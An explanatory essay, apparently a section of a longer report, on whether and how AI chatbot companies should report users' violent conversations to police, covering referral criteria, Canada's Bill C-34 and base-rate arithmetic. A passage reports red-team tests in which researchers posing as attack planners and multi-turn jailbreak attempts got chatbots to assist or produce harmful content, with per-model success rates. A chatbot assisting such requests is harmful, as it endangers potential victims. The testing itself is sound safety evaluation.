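In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for conversations with AI to have privacy similar to that of conversations with a "therapist or a lawyer or a doctor". Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* (2025) quotes Futurism's view that this was hard to reconcile with the company's August notice about reporting users to the police.

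Professional confidentiality already has exceptions, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. Doctors and therapists may break confidentiality to prevent serious violence, and most American lawyers may do so to prevent a reasonably certain death. In September 2025, Altman made similar exceptions to his own proposal, for threats to life and plans to harm others.

OpenAI's practice differs from the professional model in other ways. A therapist learns about a danger by listening to a patient, while OpenAI runs software over the words of hundreds of millions of people. The therapist also owes the patient a duty of confidentiality that a court or licensing board can enforce, whereas OpenAI reserves the right in its US privacy policy to share data to protect the company's property.

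Altman's proposal also combines two kinds of protection. *Confidentiality* stops a professional from volunteering what a client has said, and *privilege* stops a court from forcing the professional to reveal it. Altman had complained in particular that a court could make OpenAI produce users' chats in a lawsuit, which privilege would prevent. OpenAI has its own reasons to want privilege, since in December 2025 a federal court ordered it to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright case. Privilege alone would not stop OpenAI from reporting a user to the police, so people worried about referrals need confidentiality, which would restrict OpenAI itself.

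### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* offers a reason why passing on a private conversation can be wrong even when the company obtained it lawfully. Nissenbaum, an American philosopher of technology, set out the theory in a 2004 article and in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. People share information within a particular setting, such as a clinic, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed that her employer may know. On this view, privacy requires that information move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stay secret.

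The theory describes any flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle* (the condition under which the information moves). Cheon and colleagues use these elements to trace what happens to a chat.

When the woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the sheriff's office, she was both the sender and the main subject. The recipient was Claude and, through it, Anthropic. The type of information was her thoughts and feelings, and the transmission principle was that the company would use her words to produce a reply. When Anthropic reported her, she was still the main subject, but the company became the sender and law enforcement became the recipient. The information could now include her account details, and the new transmission principle was that the company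 could share it because it had judged her dangerous.

Changing even one element creates a different flow of information, which needs its own justification. The theory allows the new flow if it passes Nissenbaum's test, which involves identifying what has changed and weighing the effects on values such as autonomy, freedom and the balance of power. A report that stops a shooting could pass this test.

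Contextual integrity works best where norms are old and familiar, as in medicine, and chatbots are too new to have such norms. Cheon and colleagues therefore borrow norms from settings that partly resemble a chat. People confess dangerous thoughts in counselling, as they do in chats, but a counsellor is a professional who owes them confidentiality. Email is like a chat in being private and stored by a company, but people address it to another person. Companies store and monitor social media posts, as they do chats, but people write posts for others to read. Cheon and colleagues take their safeguards from counselling and email because users don't write chats for an audience. Someone who favours more reporting could answer that company monitoring is the more important resemblance, which would make social media the better model, and contextual integrity gives no way to decide between these views.

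### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues derive eight criteria from those settings and classify each as *required*, *presumptive* or *recommended*. A referral that fails a required criterion cannot be justified. One that fails a presumptive criterion needs a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. One that fails a recommended criterion may still be justified, but it protects the user less.

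They compare three bodies of US law that allow disclosure to prevent harm. The Stored Communications Act has an emergency exception. HIPAA, the health privacy law, lets a doctor or hospital disclose patient information if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. California has two rules for psychotherapists, one on when they may disclose a threat and one on when they must protect a victim.

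| Criterion | What it asks | Strength | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required | All three laws |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive | All three laws, in some form |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is in danger? | Presumptive | California only |
| 4. Judgement | Does the decision rest on facts in the conversation? Does a person review it first? Has the company published the factors that decide? | Required | All three laws for the factual basis; the rest is their own proposal |
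| 5. Recipient | Do the police receive only risks to others, and not self-harm? | Recommended | HIPAA in part; leaving out self-harm is their own proposal |
| 6. Minimal information | Does the company say what types of data it hands over, and hand over only what is necessary? | Required | HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act |
| 7. Later use | Does the state separately control use of the chat to punish its author? | Recommended, for the state | Federal law on addiction-treatment records |
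| 8. Notice | Does the company explain its criteria and procedure in advance, and tell the user about a referral once the danger has passed? | Required in advance; recommended afterwards | HIPAA for advance notice; later notice is their own proposal |

Cheon and colleagues depart from the three laws they compare in how strongly they weight two criteria. All three laws require some kind of urgency, so by the logic of the comparison imminence should be a required criterion, but they make it only presumptive. They require human review, although none of the laws does. They are open about both choices. They want a person to be responsible for a decision that can end in an arrest, and they made imminence presumptive because a strict version would miss someone who is visibly preparing an attack but has not said when.

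Their narrow exception allows a company to report a user even when the date and target are unknown, if the conversation concretely shows the means and the preparations. A human reviewer must also have confirmed that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of doing so. Their example is a user who writes that he has bought a gun to carry out an attack, but has not chosen a day or a place. The exception does not cover a user who angrily writes "I want to kill them" but shows no sign of a weapon or a plan. The company can point him to counselling instead.

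Some conversations involve both kinds of risk, as when a user writes that he will hurt his family and then kill himself. Cheon and colleagues would send the police only the part about the family, if it meets the other criteria, and refer the suicide risk to a crisis service. This separation would be harder to maintain in practice. Officers going to the house would surely want to know that the man is suicidal, and information that helps them protect the family arguably counts as necessary under the sixth criterion.

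Even a rule this narrow allows some false positives. The man in San Francisco named Anthropic's chief executive and wrote that he had bought a rifle, though press reports mention no date. He says he was joking, but the exception would have allowed the referral if a reviewer had believed him. The criteria give less support to the report about the man in Namyangju, who named a building and a method but, as far as press accounts show, gave no date and no sign of preparation.

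### Whether the exception answers Tumbler Ridge

One objection to this approach is that OpenAI has already tried it. The company did not report Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025 because it judged that her account did not meet a strict imminence test. Cheon and colleagues accept that this threshold decided the outcome, because OpenAI's software had found the account and its staff had reviewed it. They also accept that warnings and bans are not always enough, since banning her did not prevent the attack.

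The exception fixes the flaw in the old test, because reviewers could have reported a user who had obtained a weapon or scouted a school even if the attack was still months away. But it is doubtful that Van Rootselaar fit this description in June 2025. The Star, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that her exchanges discussed gun violence. Journalists have since published replies about shotguns, but without dates that would tie them to the flagged account. If she only described violent scenes, the exception would not have applied, and a company following all eight criteria would have done what OpenAI did.

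Grenada Chronicle reported that on 14 October 2026, US authorities charged a man from Washington State with conspiring with Van Rootselaar to plan the attack. The charge is unproven. If the two were already planning it in June 2025, police with a reason to investigate might have found out, whereas OpenAI's reviewers could only read what she had typed.

OpenAI's current rule instead lets reviewers infer an imminent danger that the user has not spelled out. The narrow exception covers a man who has bought a rifle for an attack next year, but OpenAI's rule, read literally, would not. OpenAI's rule could cover a user whose messages suggest that he is about to become violent but mention no preparations or target. Cheon and colleagues would not refer him, and they worry that a rule like OpenAI's leads companies to refer people for what they might do rather than for plans they have revealed.

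The exception answers the objection that a privacy rule must ignore anyone who hasn't set a date for an attack. On the public evidence, though, it probably would not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge. A rule that keeps conversations private when people only write about violence will also protect a few people who later commit it, and anyone who prefers the rule has to accept that openly.

The exception may also allow disclosures that the Stored Communications Act does not, if the Act covers chatbots. For example, buying a gun for an attack at some unknown time might not count as an emergency under the Act.

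### A judge between the warning and the punishment

Wilkins reports that Florida prosecutors filed a second-degree felony charge against the woman who threatened the sheriff's office, over what she had written to Claude. In cases like this, Cheon and colleagues want legislatures to require a judge's approval before the state can use a referred conversation to punish someone for the conversation itself. The judge could examine whether the referral met the first four criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack.

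A conversation that is evidence of some other crime would go through the ordinary procedures. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck) describes another Florida case, in which a man had told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend, according to a police affidavit. He allegedly described waiting by her car to shoot her after volleyball practice. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which notified the local police in May. The police learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts. The charges concerned the messages he had sent her, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). No special approval would have been necessary, because the chats were only evidence of what he had done to her.

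The judge's role is modeled on a federal law on addiction treatment, section 290dd-2 of title 42 of the US Code. Congress worried that people would avoid treatment if prosecutors could use their records to convict them. The law bars prosecutors from using those records against a patient unless the patient consents or a court orders it. Under its regulations, a judge may allow a prosecution to use the records only for an extremely serious crime, such as one that threatens someone's life. The judge must also weigh the public interest against the harm to the patient and to treatment.

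Those regulations also let clinic staff tell the police about a patient who threatens them or commits a crime on the premises. A legislature that copied this exception for chatbots would give less privacy to users who threaten the AI company itself, like the men in San Francisco and Namyangju.

Cheon and colleagues admit that the analogy is loose, since most people don't open a chatbot to get treatment. Psychotherapy offers a closer parallel that they do not use. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a postal worker had told his therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor, and prosecutors charged him with making the threat. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that the therapists' duty to warn the supervisor did not entitle the government to use the patient's words against him. The court treated warning and punishment as separate questions, as the proposal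 for chatbots would.

Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Auster* (2008), because the patient knew that his therapist would pass on his threats and so could not claim that they were confidential. That reasoning creates a problem for the eighth criterion. A company that clearly tells its users it reports threats is being fair to them, but without a statute to protect the chat, it may also destroy their best argument for keeping it out of court.

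A judge's approval would also come too late to prevent some of the harm, such as deputies coming to the Florida woman's door. But it might have made someone independent read the threats in context early. This matters because the public account rests on an arrest report. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) covered it.

### Threats staged to send police to someone else

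The eight criteria rest on the assumption that the police will visit the person who typed the threat. In *swatting*, a hoaxer exploits that kind of assumption by reporting a fake emergency at someone else's address so that armed officers, such as an American SWAT team, raid it. In 2017 a caller invented a shooting and hostage situation in Wichita, Kansas, and a police officer killed Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old man who had nothing to do with the hoax.

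The Futurism article that Slashdot quotes asked in August 2025 how OpenAI would stop people from using ChatGPT to trick police into going to someone's home. A hoaxer could open an account in the victim's name, mention the victim's address and write threats until the company called the police. No reported case shows anyone doing this. A hoax phone call is quicker, and a company's reviewers have time to notice that an account is new. However, police may trust a report from OpenAI or Anthropic more than an anonymous call. A hoaxer who broke into the victim's real account would be harder to catch, because the payment details and chat history would be genuine.

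Some privacy safeguards make this trick easier. If companies publish the facts that lead to a referral, as the fourth criterion requires, they also tell a hoaxer what to write. The sixth criterion requires companies to hand over as little as possible, and a company that applied it crudely might leave out login records showing an unfamiliar device in another city. Those records protect an innocent account holder much better than another page of the conversation would. A careful report would leave out unrelated chats and explain how the company connected the account to a particular person and how sure it is of that connection.

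## The case for regulating company procedures, not single reports

A law that requires companies to report users, or mostly forbids it, has to describe in advance which conversations police should see. Legislators are badly placed to do that. The men Anthropic reported in San Francisco and Namyangju both said they had been joking. Whether to believe such a claim depends on details no legislature could list, such as what the user wrote last month and whether he often swears at the chatbot.

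Supporters of procedural regulation would leave each decision to the company and regulate how it decides. A law can require an *escalation policy*, a written procedure for moving a case from flag to review to referral. It can also make the company publish the policy and let inspectors check that staff follow it. Food law works partly like this. Since 1997, American seafood processors have had to identify the points where fish can become unsafe, set controls there and keep records for federal inspectors.

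Inspectors can also look at cases that never reach a court or a newspaper. Lawsuits usually start after someone has been hurt, but an inspector can read a sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed last month, when the company may still have time to act. An inspector at OpenAI in the autumn of 2025 could have asked how many people the company had banned for violent activity and then let back in under a new account. The question might have led OpenAI to Jesse Van Rootselaar's second account, or at least shown that the company couldn't answer it.

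### A framework from New York University

The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* (2026) develops this idea for the United States. Americans dial 911 for the police or an ambulance and 988 for a suicide and crisis line, and the report concerns users whose situations fall between the two. A chatbot company may see private signs that someone is planning violence before that person has made a public threat or clearly broken the law.

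The framework separates what a company does itself from what it tells the government. A company would refer "credible, specific, and imminent threats of serious violence" to the authorities after a person reviewed them. It would have discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal. If the user seems to be in crisis, the 988 crisis line is a possible source of support.

The NYU Center on Tech Policy's central requirement is that chatbot companies covered by the law maintain, disclose and follow a violence escalation policy. The center pairs this with privacy protections and rejects a general monitoring duty. It would also hold companies accountable for carrying out the policy in good faith. This resembles a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from liability if it follows a stated procedure in good faith. A company that missed an attacker would presumably be protected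 if it had followed a sound policy, but not if it had ignored its own policy.

The framework's test for referral is stricter than the one OpenAI now uses, because it requires the threat to be specific. In June 2025, it would probably still have left the decision about Van Rootselaar to OpenAI's discretion, but it would have given staff a published policy to point to when they disagreed with their leaders.

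Companies also have less discretion than it seems if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Outside an emergency, a company would mostly be choosing whether to warn the user, close the account or suggest a helpline.

Counsellors at the 988 helpline can involve emergency services, including the police, when they think someone's life is in danger, though they do this in only a small share of contacts. The advantage is that a trained person has talked to the user first, which no reviewer at an AI company has done. But the service exists mainly for people at risk of suicide, and someone who calmly plans to kill a colleague may see no reason to call it.

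The requirement to disclose the policy could conflict with the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law probably forced companies to speak about contested subjects. A company's account of when it calls the police is closer to a plain fact about its service, so a law limited to that would have a better chance in court.

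### The argument for starting with the chatbot's design

Owen and Hayes (2026), two researchers at McGill University in Montreal, wrote to two Canadian ministers on 24 February, two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge killings. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, they argued that mandatory reporting to police would make companies watch and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily" with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They also argued that it would rely entirely on a last resort and neglect the earlier design decisions that could stop a user from reaching the point where a report is needed.

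They use "design" to cover things like how a company assesses its product's risks, what safeguards it builds in and how it treats minors. They wanted a regulator to require companies to publish plans for reducing those risks. They also wanted it to know how each company flags content, when it calls the police and how it handles cases that cross borders. Canada had no such regulator in February, so its ministers had to summon OpenAI's executives to ask about these procedures.

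Owen and Hayes concede that OpenAI's stated fear of harming young people through unannounced police visits is "not entirely unreasonable". They object that a company in San Francisco weighed that harm against the danger to Canadians by itself, in private. Their objection is about who decides, and OpenAI could have reached the same decision under a regulator's oversight.

They describe reporting as a mechanism that starts working only when harm is imminent, which fits OpenAI's old threshold better than a lower one. OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar eight months before the attack, early enough for police to look into her if the rule had called for a report.

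### Two tests of what chatbots will help with

The argument about design holds only if companies can build chatbots that behave much better than some do now. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, tested this with CNN. Researchers posed as people planning violence and collected 720 responses from ten chatbots. Their prompts included clues, such as racist remarks and incel terminology, to see whether the chatbots would detect them.

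Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97 per cent of responses. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Claude was also the only one that consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76 per cent of its responses, and it often offered a crisis helpline.

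OpenAI rejected the study's methods as flawed and misleading. The results do depend heavily on what counts as help. A chatbot that tells someone where a school's entrances are may add little to what is already on the school's website. But a receptionist who had just heard a visitor talk about shooting people would not give him that information. The test measured whether chatbots take such talk into account, which is fair to measure even if it shows less about how much more dangerous the user becomes. Companies also replace their models every few months, so the percentages may describe products people no longer use.

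In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a Canadian team (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tried 420 times to steer ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI into producing harmful content over several messages, in English and French. They fully succeeded 145 times, or in 35 per cent of attempts. They tested both the consumer websites and the versions developers use to build their own software, because a company can add safeguards to one and not the other.

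Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Anthropic's model and 62 per cent of the time against Gemini. The rate on Gemini's consumer website was slightly higher than its overall figure, at 67 per cent, so any safeguards Google had added there offered essentially no protection. Attacks on Meta AI succeeded only 5 per cent of the time because a separate classifier blocks harmful requests before the model responds.

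Meta AI therefore did nearly as badly as possible in one test and very well in the other. Some of the difference may come from updates, but the tests also measured different things. The Canadian team tried to extract content that is harmful on its face, such as incitement to violence, which a filter can recognise from the request. Someone planning an attack may ask only ordinary questions, and a filter that checks each request separately is unlikely to block any of them. A company can do well on the first problem while barely addressing the second, which is closer to what its reviewers face.

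The 35 per cent figure combines six types of content from Canada's pending digital safety bill, including hatred, bullying and content that encourages children to harm themselves, so it is not a failure rate for violence either. The authors think the results justify minimum standards in law, and Taylor Owen, who also wrote the February letter, has long wanted such a law. Still, the gap between 2 and 62 per cent shows that at least one company could do far better with technology that already existed.

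Companies with better-designed chatbots would still have to decide whether to call the police. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT repeatedly refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's requests, and she still carried out the attack.

### Sending the user to someone who can help

A chatbot can refer users to help as well as refuse requests. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, connects users in crisis with suitable helplines, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired it. In 2026 it said it was planning to extend the service to people at risk of violent extremism. Its plan combines a chatbot trained for such conversations with referrals to human support.

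This service could reach people long before any rule would allow a call to the police. A teenager who has begun repeating slogans from an extremist forum has threatened nobody, but might talk to someone who knows how people leave such groups. A company that bans him immediately loses the chance to offer him that conversation. When the plan became public, ThroughLine had not decided whether the service would ever alert the authorities. That decision matters because people may treat a helpline that can report them much as they treat the police.

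The service also needs someone available to help. Many countries have a suicide line, but far fewer have one for people drawn to extremist violence. A man who wants to kill his former wife may need a different kind of help.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would put much of this into law. It would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and give large chatbot services duties that the commission could enforce. The table lists the parts of the bill related to violence, based on the first-reading text in House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The RCMP is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal police force.

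| Subject | What the bill provides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's replies (sections 49 and 53) | Adequate measures against harmful content, and against encouraging acts that could kill or seriously injure someone | The company |
| A user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone (section 51) | The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service with a human available at that moment | The company |
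| Digital safety plan (section 58) | The company must publish a plan that covers its criteria for notifying police, if it has any, and how many times it notified them | The company |
| When to notify the police (section 17) | The Commission must issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, what information to send and how | The Commission; companies "should" follow |
| Searching (section 12) | No duty to search proactively for harmful content | Nobody |
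| Review (section 128) | A review within three years, and then a report that recommends whether to make notification compulsory | The minister |

The bill covers chatbots that can simulate "a sustained human-like relationship", whatever their makers intended them for, so it probably includes ChatGPT and Claude. The government would set the number of users above which the duties apply, and could extend them to a smaller service that poses a significant risk. The bill exempts private messages between people on social media from the duties, but not private conversations with a chatbot.

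The bill would require automated monitoring of conversations for signs of violence, despite its promise that companies need not search. That promise, in section 12, concerns *harmful content*, which the bill defines as a list of seven types. Section 51 requires a chatbot to stop when a user expresses an intention to kill, and a company can comply only if its software checks every message for that. This monitoring is less intrusive than it could be, because the software would not have to keep a record or alert a human reviewer.

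Section 51 also applies more widely than any company's threshold for calling the police, because it does not require the threat to be credible or imminent, or to name anyone. The man in Namyangju would easily have met its threshold. That seems reasonable for a measure that interrupts an angry user for a few seconds to show a phone number, though it may annoy a novelist whose narrator plans a murder if the software can't distinguish the writer from the character.

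### What the public would learn

Companies would disclose more in the safety plans than they do now. Under section 58, OpenAI would have to give the Commission the number of its notifications, the name of each agency notified, and the circumstances of each case. The published version would leave out the circumstances and anything else about a notification that could prejudice a criminal investigation.

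Companies may also leave trade secrets and confidential technical information out of the published plan. A company could argue that its referral criteria qualify, since a user who knows them can word messages to avoid meeting them. If the Commission accepted this argument, it would know the criteria but the public would not. That would still be better than in February 2026, when the Canadian government had to learn OpenAI's threshold from a letter.

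A more serious omission is that the bill requires companies to report how many complaints users make about the chatbot, but does not expressly require them to report how many conversations their own software flagged or how many of those their reviewers dismissed. Without the number of internal flags, the Commission could know that a company had called the police 50 times but not whether its reviewers had considered 60 cases or 60,000. The Commission could fix this by regulation, because section 58 lets it demand other information.

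The bill also lets employees make submissions to the Commission about their company's safety measures and ask it to keep their names confidential. The OpenAI employees who reportedly wanted to alert the authorities in June 2025 could have used such a channel. Reporting to a regulator could not have replaced calling the police about one user, but the regulator could have started asking why OpenAI's rule led it not to call.

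### The guidelines on calling the police

Section 17 is the closest the bill comes to a referral threshold. It requires the Commission to write guidelines about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. Suspecting a risk is a low bar that doesn't require an imminent threat, a plan or a named victim. Reviewers could probably have applied it to Van Rootselaar's first account if the messages were as alarming as some staff reportedly thought.

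But this phrase only defines the subject of the guidelines. The Commission must still decide when a company should make the call, and it could choose a much narrower test. It would first have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and if it rejected a recommendation, it would have to explain why to the Privacy Commissioner. It must also consider freedom of expression and privacy.

The bill does not list breaking a guideline as a violation, so a company could ignore the guidelines without paying a fine. But a family suing after an attack could cite them as evidence of what a careful company does, and a judge might well agree.

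Section 52 could also turn the guidelines into a duty. It requires companies to take any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The Commission writes those regulations and could arguably use them to make companies notify the police. The Privacy Commissioner's formal right to make recommendations does not cover these regulations. The government would probably answer that Parliament can't have meant section 52 to allow compulsory notification, because under section 128 the minister is to recommend later whether to introduce it. A one-sentence amendment could settle the point.

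### Its stage in Parliament and the Charter

The government introduced the bill on 10 June 2026. MPs debated it over three days in October, and the House of Commons heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). On 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and go through the Senate.

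Most of the argument in Parliament is about the part of the bill that would keep children under 16 off social media. The rules on chatbots and the police have had far less attention, although they would apply to adults' private conversations.

The justice minister must publish a Charter Statement for every government bill, setting out which constitutional rights the bill may affect. The statement on this bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), reached the House on 19 October. It lists section 8 of the Charter, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the state, among the rights the bill engages. A law that authorises a search must strike an appropriate balance and intrude on privacy "no more than reasonably necessary". Karadeglija's *Social media ban for under-16s consistent with Charter, government says* (2026) reports that the government considers the bill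 consistent with the Charter.

The statement is not a legal opinion, and a court could take a different view, particularly of the police guidelines. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police conducted a search when they asked an internet provider to identify a customer, even though the provider answered voluntarily. A company that reports a user without being asked is in a different position, but less so if it is following guidelines that a public body wrote after consulting the police.

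### An unfinished threshold

One criticism of C-34 is that it avoids the hardest decision. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complains that the bill leaves dozens of important issues to later regulations. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault warns that this creates uncertainty about the bill's scope. One government MP defended the approach by saying that a bill addressing all these issues would run to 1,500 pages.

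Geist quotes a Conservative MP, Jacob Mantle, who cited the government's own estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules or giving guidance. Until then, each company would keep using its own threshold. The review that must recommend for or against a reporting duty could begin as late as three years after its section of the law comes into force. The minister then has a year after the review ends to report to Parliament.

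The delay has a purpose, because nobody yet has good figures on referrals. With two or three years of safety plans to study, the Commission could write a better threshold than Parliament could today, and it can change a guideline much faster than Parliament can amend a statute. But this argument holds only if the plans contain the right numbers, which makes the missing figure for dismissed flags more important.

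### Whether fines would lead to more reports

A company that broke the law could face a penalty of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continues counts separately. The maximum rises to 20 million dollars or 5 per cent for disobeying an order of the Commission. The Justice Centre (2026) argues that vague duties for chatbots, backed by a powerful regulator, will push companies to censor too much. Its vice president predicted in the Epoch Times that companies will also make more reports to the police, for the same reason.

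The bill gives companies less reason to over-report than a banking-style duty would, because it sets no fine for failing to notify the police about a threat. A company accused of a violation can also defend itself by showing *due diligence*, meaning that it took reasonable care to prevent the violation.

Section 51 would create the pressure less directly. A company can face a fine for failing to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill, so it will set its software to interrupt readily. If it logs those interruptions, it has a record that it noticed each of these users. After an attack, the victims' lawyers will ask why the company thought a message serious enough for a crisis line but not for the police. Since the company faces no fine for calling the police too often, calling them is its safest choice.

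The bill does little to counter this pressure. It says that social media companies need not "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression" to meet their duties, but it has no such clause for chatbots' duties on harmful content and crises. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that OpenMedia, a Canadian digital-rights group, asked the committee in November to build the protection of rights into the safety plans. For chatbots, that could mean making companies report how often their referrals turned out to concern someone harmless, which the police would have to tell them.

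### When a procedure becomes paperwork

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to laws against discrimination and found that many set up policies and grievance offices that changed little. Judges then often treated the existence of these structures as evidence that the employer was fair. A chatbot company could similarly adopt an impressive escalation policy but employ too few reviewers to carry it out.

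A banking case led to a larger penalty. American law requires banks to run a programme against money laundering, and TD Bank had one. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges after failing to monitor about 18 trillion dollars of customer activity over six years, and it agreed to pay roughly 3 billion dollars. So regulators can punish a company whose procedure exists mainly on paper, but criminals had been moving money through TD Bank for years before anyone punished it.

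C-34 provides some protection against this. Companies must say how many people and what other resources they devote to compliance, and how they measure whether their safeguards work. Inspectors can demand documents, and a company that misleads the Commission commits a violation. Accredited researchers can apply for access to company data, but not to data about the circumstances of police referrals.

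On referrals, however, the bill requires less procedure than its reputation suggests. Section 58 requires a company to describe the criteria, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police. A company with no criteria can comply by saying so. An inspector could check whether the company described its procedure honestly, but would have a much weaker basis for demanding a better one. The NYU framework is stronger here because it would require a company to have an escalation policy and follow it.

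Canadian MPs could still borrow that requirement. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary has asked them to list in the bill some subjects that safety plans must address, according to MediaPolicy.ca. Her examples concern the design and moderation of social media, but a similar amendment could require every large chatbot company to have a policy on violent conversations and name someone to decide when the reviewers disagree.

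## Whether conversations that precede violence can be told from the rest

An escalation policy can name who decides, but that person still has to judge whether a user means what he wrote. People who want a duty to report tend to believe that reviewers and police can judge this well enough to justify the mistakes, while people who put privacy first tend to doubt it. Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly flag harmless people, and both sides have to account for this.

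### Why an accurate detector is mostly wrong

Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and 800 of them are planning an attack. Suppose also that a detector flags 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The 800 million matches OpenAI's older count of its weekly users, and the other numbers are illustrative.

The detector flags 720 of the 800 people planning an attack and about 800,000 harmless people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is correct. Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they keep 80 per cent of the true flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones, the company refers 576 people who are planning an attack and about 8,000 who aren't. About 7 per cent of its referrals are correct, and it misses the other 224 planners.

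The general formula is:

share of referrals that are right = (p × d × k) / (p × d × k + (1 − p) × f × w)

Here *p* is the share of users who are planning an attack. The detector flags a share *d* of planners and a share *f* of harmless users. Reviewers keep a share *k* of the flagged planners and a share *w* of the flagged harmless users. The assumptions in the table change one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Right referrals | Wrong referrals | Share right |
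|---|---|---|---|
| None | 576 | 8,000 | 7% |
| Detector flags every planner | 640 | 8,000 | 7% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless users | 576 | 800 | 42% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless users | 576 | 80,000 | 0.7% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 576 | 800 | 42% |
| 8,000 users are planning an attack | 5,760 | 8,000 | 42% |
| 80 users are planning an attack | 58 | 8,000 | 0.7% |

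Catching more planners barely changes the share, because the detector already catches most of them. The share depends far more on how many planners there are and how often the system flags harmless people or keeps them flagged after review. The number of planners is the least certain assumption, because a company can test its detector and train its reviewers, but nobody knows how many of its users are planning violence.

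The number also depends on what counts as an attack. The United Nations put the world's homicide rate in 2021 at about 5.8 per 100,000 people. At that rate, 800 million people would commit roughly 46,000 killings a year, so 800 looks far too low if every killing counts as an attack. But many killings follow a sudden quarrel, and the killer has nothing to tell a chatbot beforehand. Using 46,000 in the formula therefore also means lowering the 90 per cent detection rate, probably by a lot.

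Reviewing 800,000 flags at ten minutes each would also take about 67 full-time staff for a year. If the detector wrongly flagged that many people every week, the company would need more than 3,300 reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI has only a handful of people to search millions of ChatGPT messages, and that they are falling behind. Reviewers under that pressure may well do worse than the example assumes.

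OpenAI's real system made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 800 a year, far below the more than 8,500 a year in the example. Its reviewers may be much better than the imaginary ones at dismissing harmless cases, or they may be missing more of the dangerous ones.

### How likely violence must be before a referral is worth it

A company might reasonably make referrals even if most of them are wrong. Doctors send many healthy people for cancer tests because missing a tumour is much worse than doing an unnecessary scan. How sure a reviewer should be before making a referral depends on how much harm a wrong referral does compared with a missed threat.

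Let *P* be the probability that a user will commit violence if nobody intervenes. Let *B* be the benefit of referring someone who would have done so, and *C* the cost of referring someone who wouldn't. On average, a referral does *P* × *B* of good and (1 − *P*) × *C* of harm. It is worth making when the good is greater, and rearranging that condition gives:

refer when P > C / (B + C)

Two people can agree that a user has a 7 per cent chance of committing violence and still disagree about whether to call the police. One thinks a right referral does 99 times as much good as a wrong one does harm, so she would call whenever the chance of violence is above 1 / (99 + 1), or 1 per cent, and she calls. The other puts the ratio at four to one, which gives a threshold of 1 / (4 + 1), or 20 per cent, so he doesn't call. More evidence about the user's intentions would settle their disagreement only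 if it moved the estimate below 1 per cent or above 20 per cent.

A ratio of four to one need not be callous, even when lives are at stake, because *B* counts only the harm a referral prevents, and *C* can include users who stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear the police. If the first person comes to think that the police would prevent only one attack in ten, her ratio falls from 99 to 9.9, even though she values life as highly as before. Her threshold rises to about 9 per cent, so she would no longer refer this user.

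The 7 per cent in the earlier example is an average over thousands of referrals. Some of the referred users might have a 60 per cent chance of committing violence, and many others a chance well below 1 per cent. Even the person with the 20 per cent threshold would refer the high-risk users if the reviewers could identify them.

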